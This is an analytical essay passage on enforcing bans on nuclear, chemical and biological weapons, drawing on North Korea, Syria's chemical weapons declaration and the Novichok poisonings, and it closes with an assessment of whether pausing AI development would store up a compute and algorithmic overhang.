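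Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget violations, and thought sanctions would deter cautious cheats better than reckless ones. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains his distinction between two military responses. Restorative measures put the injured side back where it would have been without the treaty, while punitive measures leave the cheat worse off than if it had complied. Restoration alone is a weak deterrent, because the cheat gains if nobody responds and is no worse off if somebody does.

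A little algebra shows why. Let *G* be what the cheat gains if nobody responds, *L* what it loses if others punish it, *d* the chance of detection, and *r* the chance that others then act. Cheating pays, on average, when

*d* × *r* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

| If others act, the cheat | Chance of detection and response needed to deter it | Chance of response needed if inspectors catch 90% of violations |
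|---|---|---|
| Ends up where it started | 100% | Even certain response is not enough |
| Loses as much as it hoped to gain | Over 50% | Over 56% |
| Loses four times as much | Over 20% | Over 22% |

If inspectors caught 90 percent of violations but governments acted on only 30 percent of those, a cheat would face a 27 percent chance of a response. Perfect inspections would raise this only to 30 percent, while doubling the share that governments act on would raise it to 54 percent. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that detection deters a government only if it expects to lose more than it gains. He also thought that governments punishing a violation must be ready to spend more on defence and to risk a sharper arms race.

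Harsher penalties could also make governments less willing to find violations. David Kay, who led nuclear inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, made this point in the title of a newspaper article, *With More at Stake, Less Will Be Verified* (Kay 2002). If a finding would oblige governments to go to war, those that don't want a war have a reason to call the evidence inconclusive. Roberts suspects that some American allies have found it easier to dispute evidence than to join in punishment.

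Their doubts were sometimes reasonable. The United States failed to persuade many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners had used toxic weapons in Southeast Asia. Kay's article warned that inspections can fail against a determined regime. Four months later the United States invaded Iraq, and Kay led a search for banned weapons that found no stockpiles.

### North Korea leaves the treaty

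After inspectors caught North Korea understating its plutonium in 1992, it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The United States considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korea had thousands of guns within range of Seoul. A deal in 1994 froze the plutonium programme. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci partly credited sanctions for North Korea's agreement.

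The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. The IAEA referred the matter to the UN Security Council in February, and the Council discussed it in April without agreeing on anything. North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions on the country's nuclear programme.

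The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* lists this withdrawal among the cases that made the need for real consequences "painfully obvious". The table compares it with two others.

| Case | Time until the Security Council imposed sanctions | Time until a major attack |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, from its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 | 4 days | 5½ months |
| North Korea, from its announced withdrawal in January 2003 | 3 years 9 months | None so far |
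| Iran, from the exposure of its enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002 | 4 years 4 months | Nearly 23 years, without the Council's authority |

The Security Council can act quickly when the offence is blatant and the great powers agree. But even the coalition against Iraq took months to assemble, and a state that had kept its weapon parts might rebuild in weeks. The response window, the time between discovering a breakout and the point when nobody can counter it, could close before an army arrived.

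North Korea was poor and isolated, the evidence against it was good, and all five permanent members of the Security Council said they opposed its getting the bomb. But they also had other priorities. China and Russia were more reluctant than the United States to impose sanctions, and Washington wavered between negotiating with the regime and hoping to replace it. Roberts adds that governments in the Middle East took little interest in North Korea's violations, and those in East Asia took little interest in Iraq's.

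Sagan expects governments to respond better to violations in a world without nuclear weapons. Today some leaders can tolerate a small new arsenal because they trust their own nuclear weapons to deter it. Without those weapons, all leaders would fear a violator more and be readier to act. Sagan credits this argument to Charles Glaser, who is otherwise a critic of abolition.

Fear of the violator would probably make other states more willing to act early on. But once the violator had a usable bomb, the same fear might hold them back. In 1994 the United States had thousands of warheads and still hesitated to attack North Korea, whose main threat was artillery. Fear would help enforcement most if inspectors found the violation well before the first weapon was ready.

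### Who would decide

George Perkovich and James Acton examined these problems in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008). They favour abolition and ask how states could achieve it safely. They noted that no nuclear-armed state had even one official working full time on how to dismantle its whole arsenal under inspection. At an event on the study (Carnegie Endowment 2008), Perkovich said that enforcement deserved the most attention from policymakers, because verification would never be completely accurate.

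Perkovich and Acton think most writers on enforcement have concentrated on penalties and neglected who would decide to impose them. Early detection makes that decision harder. If inspectors found an undeclared enrichment plant that had not yet made weapon-grade uranium, its owner could say that the plant was for reactor fuel and the missing declaration was a mistake, and friendly governments might accept this. Patricia Lewis, another contributor to the Carnegie Endowment volume, writes that enforcement is patchy when the evidence is ambiguous, "as every potential violator knows".

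The Security Council is the obvious body to decide how to respond, but any of its five permanent members could veto action against itself or an ally, as Russia did to shield Syria over chemical weapons. Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico, argued in the debate volume that enlarging the Council would not help by itself and that abolition would reach a "dead end" without reform of the veto. India would probably demand a veto too if China kept one. A separate enforcement body could avoid the veto, but it might give orders that contradicted the Council's. Zia Mian, a physicist, suggested using the International Court of Justice, but Perkovich and Acton doubted that it could act in time.

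Automatic penalties would avoid a vote. Once inspectors confirmed a violation, every state would have to stop investing in the violator and selling it arms. Perkovich and Acton think governments would refuse to bind themselves this way, because they would worry about false accusations and about being punished for starting to rebuild in response to another state's breakout. The rule would also shift the political fight from what the penalty should be to whether a violation had occurred, as Kay's title suggests.

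The 2015 agreement with Iran included something close to automatic enforcement. If one of the other parties complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help restore them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China declared the move invalid and refused to recognise it, which shows that an agreement can be drafted to get around a veto and still fail to secure a great power's cooperation.

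Other proposals would make it harder to leave the treaty as North Korea did. Sagan suggests that the Council declare in advance that it would treat withdrawal by a state already found in violation as a threat to international peace. Suppliers could also require a state that left to return sensitive equipment. Perkovich and Acton would forbid violators to withdraw from an abolition treaty, and might require any other state to accept very intrusive inspections before leaving. These rules would remove a violator's legal excuse. They could work well against a country that relied on imported nuclear plants, but would have done less against North Korea, which had built its own reactor.

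### Armies, rebuilt weapons and a shared nuclear force

Perkovich and Acton think inspectors would probably discover a large breakout before it had produced many weapons, and that the violator could not hold conquered land for long against a coalition with strong conventional air forces. They think past experience suggests that nuclear weapons protect their owner from attack but do not protect it when it tries to conquer others.

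This should comfort the violator's neighbours more than it comforts the enforcers, who might have to attack the violator to disarm it. Perkovich and Acton also think a likely violator is a medium-sized power that wants the bomb to deter a larger one from intervening, which is the use for which nuclear weapons are most likely to be effective.

A coalition would also need strong conventional forces, and today those are mostly American. But *Toward a nuclear-weapons-free world* (Lodgaard, 2009) reports a suspicion that abolition is a way to preserve Western dominance, because it would remove the weapons that let weaker states offset American conventional superiority. Russia and China might demand limits on American conventional forces before disarming, which would weaken the coalition meant to protect everyone after abolition.

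No coalition could easily coerce a great power. Jonathan Schell and Pan Zhenqiang, a retired Chinese general, criticised Perkovich and Acton for saying too little about this. Perkovich and Acton conceded the point in the Carnegie Endowment's *Enforcement and the Relative Silence on Verification* (2010). Great powers may have the least need to cheat because they have large armies, but Perkovich and Acton argue that this holds only while each is confident in its conventional strength.

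A treaty could instead authorise other states to rearm, up to a fixed number of weapons, once inspectors confirmed a violation. If eight former nuclear powers could each build ten, a violator with five weapons would soon face eighty. This rule would at least distinguish states that rearmed lawfully from those that also cheated, and no government would have to start a war. But it is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so it would not deter a state that preferred a world in which everyone had nuclear weapons.

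Roger Speed, an American analyst, proposed in 1994 that the nuclear powers gradually hand their last weapons to an international force under the Security Council. This would not strictly be zero, since an international body would hold assembled weapons. Some governments might fear that the force would use them, while others might think it never would, and then it would be useless as a deterrent. The weapons would also have to be on some country's territory, where the host's army could seize them, a risk the Acheson-Lilienthal Report had recognised for nuclear plants. Perkovich and Acton conclude that states would accept such a force only if they trusted each other so much that they hardly needed it.

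### Defences that buy time

At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, President Reagan suggested to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that missile defences could protect a world without nuclear weapons. Defences that can do little against thousands of warheads might do much more against a cheat's first few. If a shield had an 80 percent chance of stopping each missile, independently of the others, it would have a 51 percent chance of stopping all of three missiles but almost no chance of stopping all of fifty. Enforcers behind such a shield would have more time and less reason to give in.

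But a violator with the same shield would have a longer lead, as in the worked race. A state rebuilding in response would need fourteen missiles for at least a 95 percent chance of getting one through. At one weapon a week, it would reach that number thirteen weeks after finishing its first. Defences would therefore help most against a small country without any, and could do harm if the violator were a great power with a good shield.

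Lodgaard considers a shared missile shield but sees serious obstacles. He wrote in 2009 that missile defence was still unproven after 25 years and $150 billion, and that countermeasures seemed simpler and cheaper. China also feared that American research would produce a breakthrough it could not match. Lodgaard expected the United States to scale its programme down, but in 2025 President Trump ordered a shield for the whole country. Lodgaard leaves open whether a shield might look more attractive once each nuclear power had only 100 or 200 weapons, though it would still not stop a bomb that arrived by ship or lorry.

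### Whether political change must come first

Most of these proposals require the great powers to cooperate against a violator, possibly one of their friends. If they could do that reliably, they would already have settled most of the quarrels that make them want nuclear weapons. Perkovich and Acton call this a "circular dynamic", since the major powers would not disarm unless their relations were stable. This strengthens Bollfrass's and Müller's reply to Schelling that governments frightened enough to race would never have disarmed, so he is criticizing a world that nobody proposes.

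In Lodgaard's account of how such a world might come about, the first American and Russian cuts would require cooperation but no new world order. Once each nuclear power was down to the low hundreds of weapons, further disarmament and political change would have to advance together. He hopes that disarmament would itself improve relations, as he thinks the 1986 Stockholm agreement on military confidence-building did near the end of the Cold War. Perkovich and Acton likewise think that early steps, such as enforcing existing treaties, would test whether the Council could be trusted with later ones.

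Abolition has to last even after the good relations that made it possible have ended. In 1997 NATO and Russia declared that they did not consider each other adversaries. In 2009 Lodgaard described the European Union and Russia as strategic partners and called many elements of their nuclear postures anachronistic. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. If the last warhead had been dismantled in 2009, Russia and the West would have faced that war with recent experience of building nuclear weapons and a growing suspicion of each other.

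George Shultz, the former secretary of state, told a 2008 conference in Oslo that few people in the early 1980s had foreseen the peaceful end of the Cold War. He meant this as encouragement, and it is a fair reason not to assume that today's hostility is permanent. But good relations between countries can also end unexpectedly, and Lodgaard himself notes that history offers few examples of great powers managing their affairs together for long.

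A defender of abolition could answer that relations usually worsen over years. Eight years passed between Russia's seizure of Crimea and its full invasion of Ukraine, long enough for worried governments to leave a treaty openly and rebuild a few weapons each under inspection. This would resemble Schelling's crash rearmament agreement, but with years to negotiate it instead of weeks. Sagan replies more broadly to the complaint that abolition requires too much wisdom from leaders. He argues that a world with many nuclear arsenals requires at least as much, and that a single failure there would do more damage.

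Lodgaard's remedy is to make rebuilding slow. He thinks the most dangerous points are just above zero, where a surprise attack might destroy an enemy's thirty weapons, and just below it, where states have no weapons but could rebuild them quickly. He would therefore have the nuclear powers keep their arsenals in the low hundreds while they eliminated their spare fissile material and weapons plants, and then dismantle the remaining weapons in one step. If governments later fell out, they would need much longer to rearm, which would give even a slow Security Council a chance to act. But the last few hundred warheads would contain enough material for a new arsenal, so the danger would continue until inspectors had seen that material made unusable.

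## The chemical weapons ban as a verified zero beside a working chemical industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, requires its members to destroy all their chemical weapons, never make more, and accept inspections. It leaves the ordinary chemical industry in place, so many members still have much of the equipment and skilled staff that a new weapons programme would need. If Schelling's argument applied to every weapon that states can rebuild, it should apply to chemical weapons.

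NTI counts 193 parties to the convention. Israel has signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed. The Japan Times' *Containing chemical weapons* (2006) contrasts the convention with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a few states keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. The chemical ban binds all its members equally, as a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would have to.

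### How the ban works

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because a list of banned chemicals would include some that industry needs and miss any that a weapons maker invented later. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that any chemical intended for use as a weapon counts as one, whether or not the treaty lists it. A town may purify its water with chlorine, but a cylinder of chlorine dropped from a helicopter is a chemical weapon. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare.

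Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also has three lists, called schedules, that guide where they look. The table shows how they divided their industrial inspections in a typical year before the pandemic.

| Group | What it covers | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as sarin and VX | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals that could help make weapons and have some industrial uses | 42 |
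| Schedule 3 | Chemicals with a possible weapons use that industry needs in large amounts | 19 |
| Unlisted | Other plants that make organic chemicals in quantity | 169 |

Each government declares its weapons, its former weapons plants and its relevant industrial sites. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. Plants handling Schedule 2 chemicals get 48 hours' notice of an inspection, and those handling Schedule 3 chemicals get five days.

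By about 2013, 80 states had declared 5,382 industrial sites. At 241 inspections a year, inspectors would need about 22 years to visit every site once, although they return more often to the riskier ones. These visits make it dangerous to misuse a declared plant, but they don't help find undeclared ones.

To deal with hidden sites, the treaty allows any member to demand a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any place in another member's territory. The accused state may cover sensitive equipment but may not refuse the visit. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

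No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any state requested the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use. Governments have preferred less formal missions, including visits to Britain, Germany and Ukraine at the host's invitation. One likely reason is that an accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources. An inspection that found nothing would also appear to clear the accused state, even if it had moved the evidence. Because no state has requested a challenge inspection in 28 years, the first request would be an unusually grave accusation.

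Governments have made few preparations for a challenge inspection. The OPCW reports that 51 members had not said where inspectors should enter the country, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies they could use. These are small obstacles, but they could delay an inspection by days in an emergency. Under an abolition treaty, inspectors would need to visit suspect sites often enough that governments did not take a visit as an insult.

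### What states gave up

Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, Syria, the United States and one that asked to remain anonymous, widely believed to be South Korea. India's national authority for the convention, NACWC, reports that a plant in Kentucky processed the last item, a rocket filled with sarin, on 7 July 2023. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) confirms that this completed the destruction of all declared stockpiles.

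Destroying the weapons took 26 years. Russia missed the final deadline of 2012 by five years and the United States by eleven, mostly because doing the work safely was slow and expensive. Other members complained but did not treat the delays as breakout, since inspectors could see the stocks shrinking. *Disposal, Destruction and Disarmament* compares the nearly complete elimination of the US chemical stockpile with the country's stalled efforts to reduce its weapons plutonium.

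The verified zero covers only declared stockpiles. South Korea has estimated that North Korea, which is outside the treaty, has thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. Some treaty members may have cheated. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker, 2026), a memo from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, says the United States, Israel and several allies believe that Iran has long had an illicit programme. Syria is the best-documented violator.

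### Syria's false declaration

In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than a thousand, in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened to bomb Syria. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to join the convention and give up its weapons. Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Business Recorder, and an American ship destroyed much of this at sea. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared. This disarmament took a large arsenal out of the government's hands during a civil war.

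But President Assad's government had not declared everything. In 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that its air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah twice with sarin and once with chlorine in March 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) infers that Syria had either hidden some sarin or started making it again. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base from which it said the attack had been launched.

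In November 2017 Russia used its Security Council veto to end the joint UN and OPCW team that had been identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW has no vetoes, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let its own staff identify the attackers. According to *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany 2026), the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days in July 2020 to declare its remaining weapons, declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks and resolve the gaps in its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. In April 2021 the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation, a mild penalty that came four years after the Ltamenah attacks.

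Inspectors had suspected since 2014 that Syria's declaration was incomplete. They listed 26 unresolved issues and settled only seven during what the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) calls "11 years of obstruction". Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) says that more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 sites, interviewed former weapons experts and received 37 boxes of documents. Buried barrels at one site contained traces of chemical warfare agents.

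Some evidence disappeared even though the government was cooperating. In August 2025, former Assad-era experts told inspectors about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The inspectors asked the authorities to keep the cylinders in place, but could not visit safely until late January, when they found them gone. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that Syrian officials said someone had removed the cylinders on 24 December and a scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors saw parts that may have come from the cylinders.

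The biggest find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. The rockets included the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In June, Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The American representative told the Security Council in September that these bombs were empty (United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026)). So the finds prove that Syria lied, but not that it still had a large arsenal ready for use.

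The Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues were still open. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report by the Syrian state news agency.

Syria's case is discouraging for nuclear abolition. Inspectors knew for a decade that Syria's account of its chemical weapons was inconsistent, but they could not find the missing items until the government fell and its former experts could talk freely. Inspectors under an abolition treaty might likewise be able to show that a declaration was false but not where the weapons were. Other governments would then have to decide whether to act on that finding or wait.

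### Poisonings and the war in Ukraine

In September 2017 the OPCW certified that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the poison. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the agent, one of the Novichok group developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

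In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia. German doctors treated him, and OPCW laboratories confirmed that he had been exposed to a Novichok-type nerve agent. Members had added several Novichok agents to Schedule 1 after Salisbury, but not this one. The treaty still banned its use as a weapon, because the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon depends on purpose. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the members' 2021 conference, notes that 55 states issued a joint statement about the poisoning. None of them demanded a challenge inspection.

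Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW's director-general replied that any toxic chemical used to kill is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

These cases are a poor test of whether inspectors could detect a military programme. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of poison, which a small laboratory could make and industrial inspections are unlikely to find. The smallest nuclear violation is much larger, since even one weapon needs kilograms of fissile material. The poisonings are better evidence about enforcement. More than twenty countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian diplomats after Salisbury, but this did not prevent the attack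 on Navalny.

Ukraine is a different problem, with many small violations on a battlefield. Inspectors have visited three times at Ukraine's request and confirmed the riot-control agent CS in several samples from the front. Soldiers can use CS to drive enemies out of a trench and into the open, where ordinary weapons can kill them. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use* reports that Dutch military intelligence has linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons. More than 2,500 people injured at the front had reported symptoms to Ukraine's health authorities.

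Russia denies the charge and accuses Ukraine of similar attacks. The OPCW has not said who used the CS, because its staff may identify perpetrators only in Syria unless the members decide otherwise. The same limit applies in Sudan, where chemical attacks have been reported in the civil war and the OPCW says its staff has "no authority to act on its own initiative". CSIS's *Rigid Structures, Evolving Threat* concludes that international organisations have shown little ability to enforce the ban, and that attempts to do more have ended consensus in the Executive Council. The council's unanimous decision on Syria in July 2026 was a welcome exception, but it came after the offending government had lost power.

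### A ban with no inspectors

Unlike the chemical weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. It took effect in 1975 and bans germ weapons completely, but it relies on members to report on themselves and complain about each other. Negotiators spent six years on a system of inspections, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspections would put military and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. The convention's support office has a handful of staff, while the OPCW has about 500.

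The Soviet Union helped to write the biological treaty, then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992, after defectors had described the programme to Western intelligence.

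Former Soviet scientists have said that they, or their superiors, did not believe the United States had ended its own programme. This is the suspicion Schelling expected in a disarmed world, and no inspector could contradict it. The suspicion may have been partly an excuse, but it gives inspections a purpose besides catching cheats, which is to let an honest state prove that it is honest.

Chemical inspectors have done better than this, though they can still miss a great deal, as they did in Syria. Their routine visits to declared industrial plants would make it hard to hide a programme with tens of thousands of workers there. They also noticed problems with Syria's declaration within about a year. By contrast, Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme after Sverdlovsk but had no agreed way to check.

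### Why cheating did not start a race

Cheating on the chemical weapons ban has not spread in the way Waltz's argument about a nuclear ban would suggest. He thought that if some states cheated, all of them would have a reason to. No member has openly resumed production in response to chemical attacks in Syria, Salisbury or Ukraine. The United States accused Russia of keeping an illegal programme and went on destroying its own stockpile. South Korea, if it was the anonymous state, finished destroying its weapons in 2008 while North Korea still had its own.

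By early 2018 every other declared stockpile was gone, and for the next five years the United States had a monopoly of sorts as the only country with declared chemical weapons. Hardly anyone outside the field noticed. If it had been the only country with nuclear weapons for those five years, every other great power would have been alarmed.

States will sometimes give up a weapon that they and their rivals could make again, and tolerate some cheating without rearming. This is evidence against the view that the ability to rebuild a weapon always leads to a race to do so. How strongly it applies to nuclear weapons depends on why states didn't rearm.

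Part of the reason is that chemical weapons rarely decide wars. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1 percent of the military deaths. Iraq used it heavily against Iran in the 1980s. It helped in some late battles, but the war ended in a stalemate. Trained troops with masks and suits can keep fighting. Chemical weapons are much more dangerous to civilians, as Ghouta showed, but a government that secretly kept some could not use them to disarm a great power. Syria's 42 bombs did not change the balance between states, but in a world without nuclear weapons, a government with 42 hidden nuclear bombs would have the only nuclear arsenal.

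States also had stronger weapons to fall back on. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that the United States kept chemical weapons because its potential enemies had them, not because it planned to use them. It could give them up and still threaten severe retaliation. Sagan's *Why the United States Should Not Use Nuclear Threats* (2000) describes an American policy of "calculated ambiguity", which left open whether the United States would answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons. In 1996, Defense Secretary William Perry promised only that the response would be "absolutely overwhelming" and "devastating". While the Senate was considering the convention in 1997, the Clinton administration said more explicitly that the United States would choose its response from "the whole range of weapons" it owned (quoted in Carnegie Council, *Rejecting the Threat of a Nuclear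 Response to Chemical Weapons Attack*, 2001).

Russia and the United States owned more than 90 percent of the declared tonnage, so nearly all the chemical weapons that states have destroyed belonged to nuclear powers. Few of the other states clearly gave up their chemical weapons by choice and without other strong protection. Iraq gave up its weapons after losing a war, and Syria did so under threat of attack. South Korea had a strong army and an alliance with the United States. Egypt has stayed out of the convention and has long linked its refusal to join to Israel's nuclear weapons, which suggests that some governments see chemical weapons as a partial answer to nuclear ones.

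Most of the convention's members had neither chemical nor nuclear weapons and joined anyway. Many had no enemy likely to attack them with chemicals, so they gave up little by joining. Countries that have never wanted nuclear weapons would probably be just as easy to recruit to an abolition treaty. The nine countries that have them would be harder to recruit, and they would be giving up the weapons that made it easier to part with chemical ones.

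The chemical ban also does little to test the idea of virtual arsenals. Ford quotes Schell's prediction that a nuclear breakout would meet "a response in kind". When states broke the chemical ban, others punished them with sanctions, expulsions and cruise missiles, without having to rebuild their own chemical weapons. If a great power rebuilt its nuclear weapons after abolition, those milder responses would probably not be enough, and the other former nuclear powers would have to decide whether to rebuild theirs too.

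## The claim that pausing AI would store up a sudden jump

Schelling worried that the means to build nuclear weapons would survive a ban on the weapons. Critics of a pause in AI development expect that the means to build stronger AI would grow during the pause. When the pause ended, AI might become much more capable within months, leaving little time to study the new systems or adapt to them.

A pause could create two kinds of overhang. A compute overhang is computing power that builds up while developers can't use it to train stronger AI. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better training methods that developers have found but not yet used at full scale. Their effects multiply, so a developer with four times the computing power, and methods that need half as much of it for the same result, can train as if it had eight times the computing power. Researchers call this combined quantity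 effective compute.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the argument most recently. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that lifting a pause could release a "massive compute and/or algorithm overhang", and that the explosive advances that followed would be riskier than steady progress. The argument has four premises:

1. Chips, algorithms or both keep improving during the pause.
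2. The pause ends, and ends suddenly.
3. Developers can use the backlog almost at once.
4. The fast jump does more harm than the pause did good.

The argument became common in 2023. That February Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that developing advanced AI sooner would probably make its arrival more gradual, because there would be less of a compute overhang. In March an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The AI researcher Nora Belrose replied that work on chips would be much harder for governments to stop than training, because chips have so many other uses, and that lifting the pause could therefore set off a rapid jump. Matthew Barnett, another researcher, argued that if everyone could foresee the jump, governments might be afraid to lift the pause and might keep extending it.

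Altman's version has its own weakness because it assumes that fast development uses up spare computing power more quickly than it attracts money for new chips. The success of AI since 2023 has drawn enormous sums into chips and data centres, so fast development may have added to the computing power that a later pause would leave idle.

### A two-year pause in numbers

Suppose that during a two-year pause, a leading developer's computing power doubles every six months and training efficiency triples each year, so that reaching the same capability takes a third as much computing as it did a year earlier. Computing power then grows 16-fold and efficiency 9-fold, so effective compute, the product of the two, grows 144-fold. If computing power only doubles each year and efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, they grow 4-fold and 2.25-fold over the pause, and effective compute grows 9-fold.

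The higher case roughly continues past trends. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites estimates that the computing used to train notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, and that efficiency grew by a factor of 2.83 a year between 2012 and 2023. The lower case assumes that a pause would slow both.

Capability grows much more slowly than effective compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 standard tests into a single scale. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues then compared models that Meta had built in several sizes from the same recipe, so that the models in each family differed mainly in the computing used to train them. This gave them the formula

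capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*,

where ln is the natural logarithm, *k* is about 0.168, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. By this formula, a 144-fold increase in effective compute is worth 0.168 × ln 144, or about 0.83 units. That is 18 months of progress at the recent rate. The table applies the same conversion to pauses that stop different things.

| What continues during the two years | Higher case: growth in effective compute | Months of ordinary progress | Lower case: growth in effective compute | Months of ordinary progress |
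|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply and algorithm research | 144 times | 18 | 9 times | 8 |
| Chip supply only | 16 times | 10 | 4 times | 5 |
| Algorithm research only | 9 times | 8 | 2.25 times | 3 |
| Neither | None | 0 | None | 0 |

These conversions are rough. The value of *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across Meta's three families of models, so a 144-fold backlog could be worth anything from 13 to 22 months. But the table shows that a huge backlog need not cancel out the whole pause. In the higher case, AI would still be about six months behind where it would have been without the pause, even if developers used the entire backlog on the first day after it ended.

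### Catching up or carrying on

The size of this jump would depend on why AI progress takes time. In 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman described two simplified models in *Cruxes for overhang*, an essay for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the first, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer that has paused quickly catches up to it. In the second, the developer resumes from where it stopped at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves it permanently two years behind. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth is somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

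The first model would be right if developers were mainly waiting for more computing power, and the second if they were mainly learning from experience. Stein-Perlman notes that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Each generation of AI also helps produce the next by bringing in revenue, investors and talented staff and by speeding up research. A pause would interrupt some of this, making a full catch-up less likely. But if it banned only the training of new models, companies could still sell their existing ones and use them to help with research.

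There is little historical evidence for the catch-up model. In late 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, also of AI Impacts, looked for other technologies that had leapt forward after an interruption. He went through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and a collection of 21 case studies. He was looking for cases where an outside cause, such as a war or a ban, had halted a clear upward trend, and where growth had then been rapid enough to move back towards the trend because some important input had kept improving.

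Heninger found only one case, and it was weak. The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, made no significant progress until 1963, and then rose sharply within two years when drivers began to use jet engines. Engineers had developed those engines for aircraft while car racing was at a standstill. But the record did not quite return to its old trend, and it soon stalled again. Optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then surged, but for their own technical reasons. Prohibition in the United States looked like a promising case, because brewing and distilling probably kept improving abroad, but Heninger could find no usable figures on costs before and after.

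One case in several hundred graphs is weaker evidence against overhangs than it sounds, because most of these technologies probably never had an outside interruption and so could not have shown a jump after one. Heninger does not give the relevant number, which is how many technologies stopped for an outside reason while their inputs kept improving. Many of the graphs also had no clear trend to return to, and few technologies have had an input that grew as fast as computing power. Heninger concludes that a jump after an AI pause is plausible but should not be the default expectation, which seems about right.

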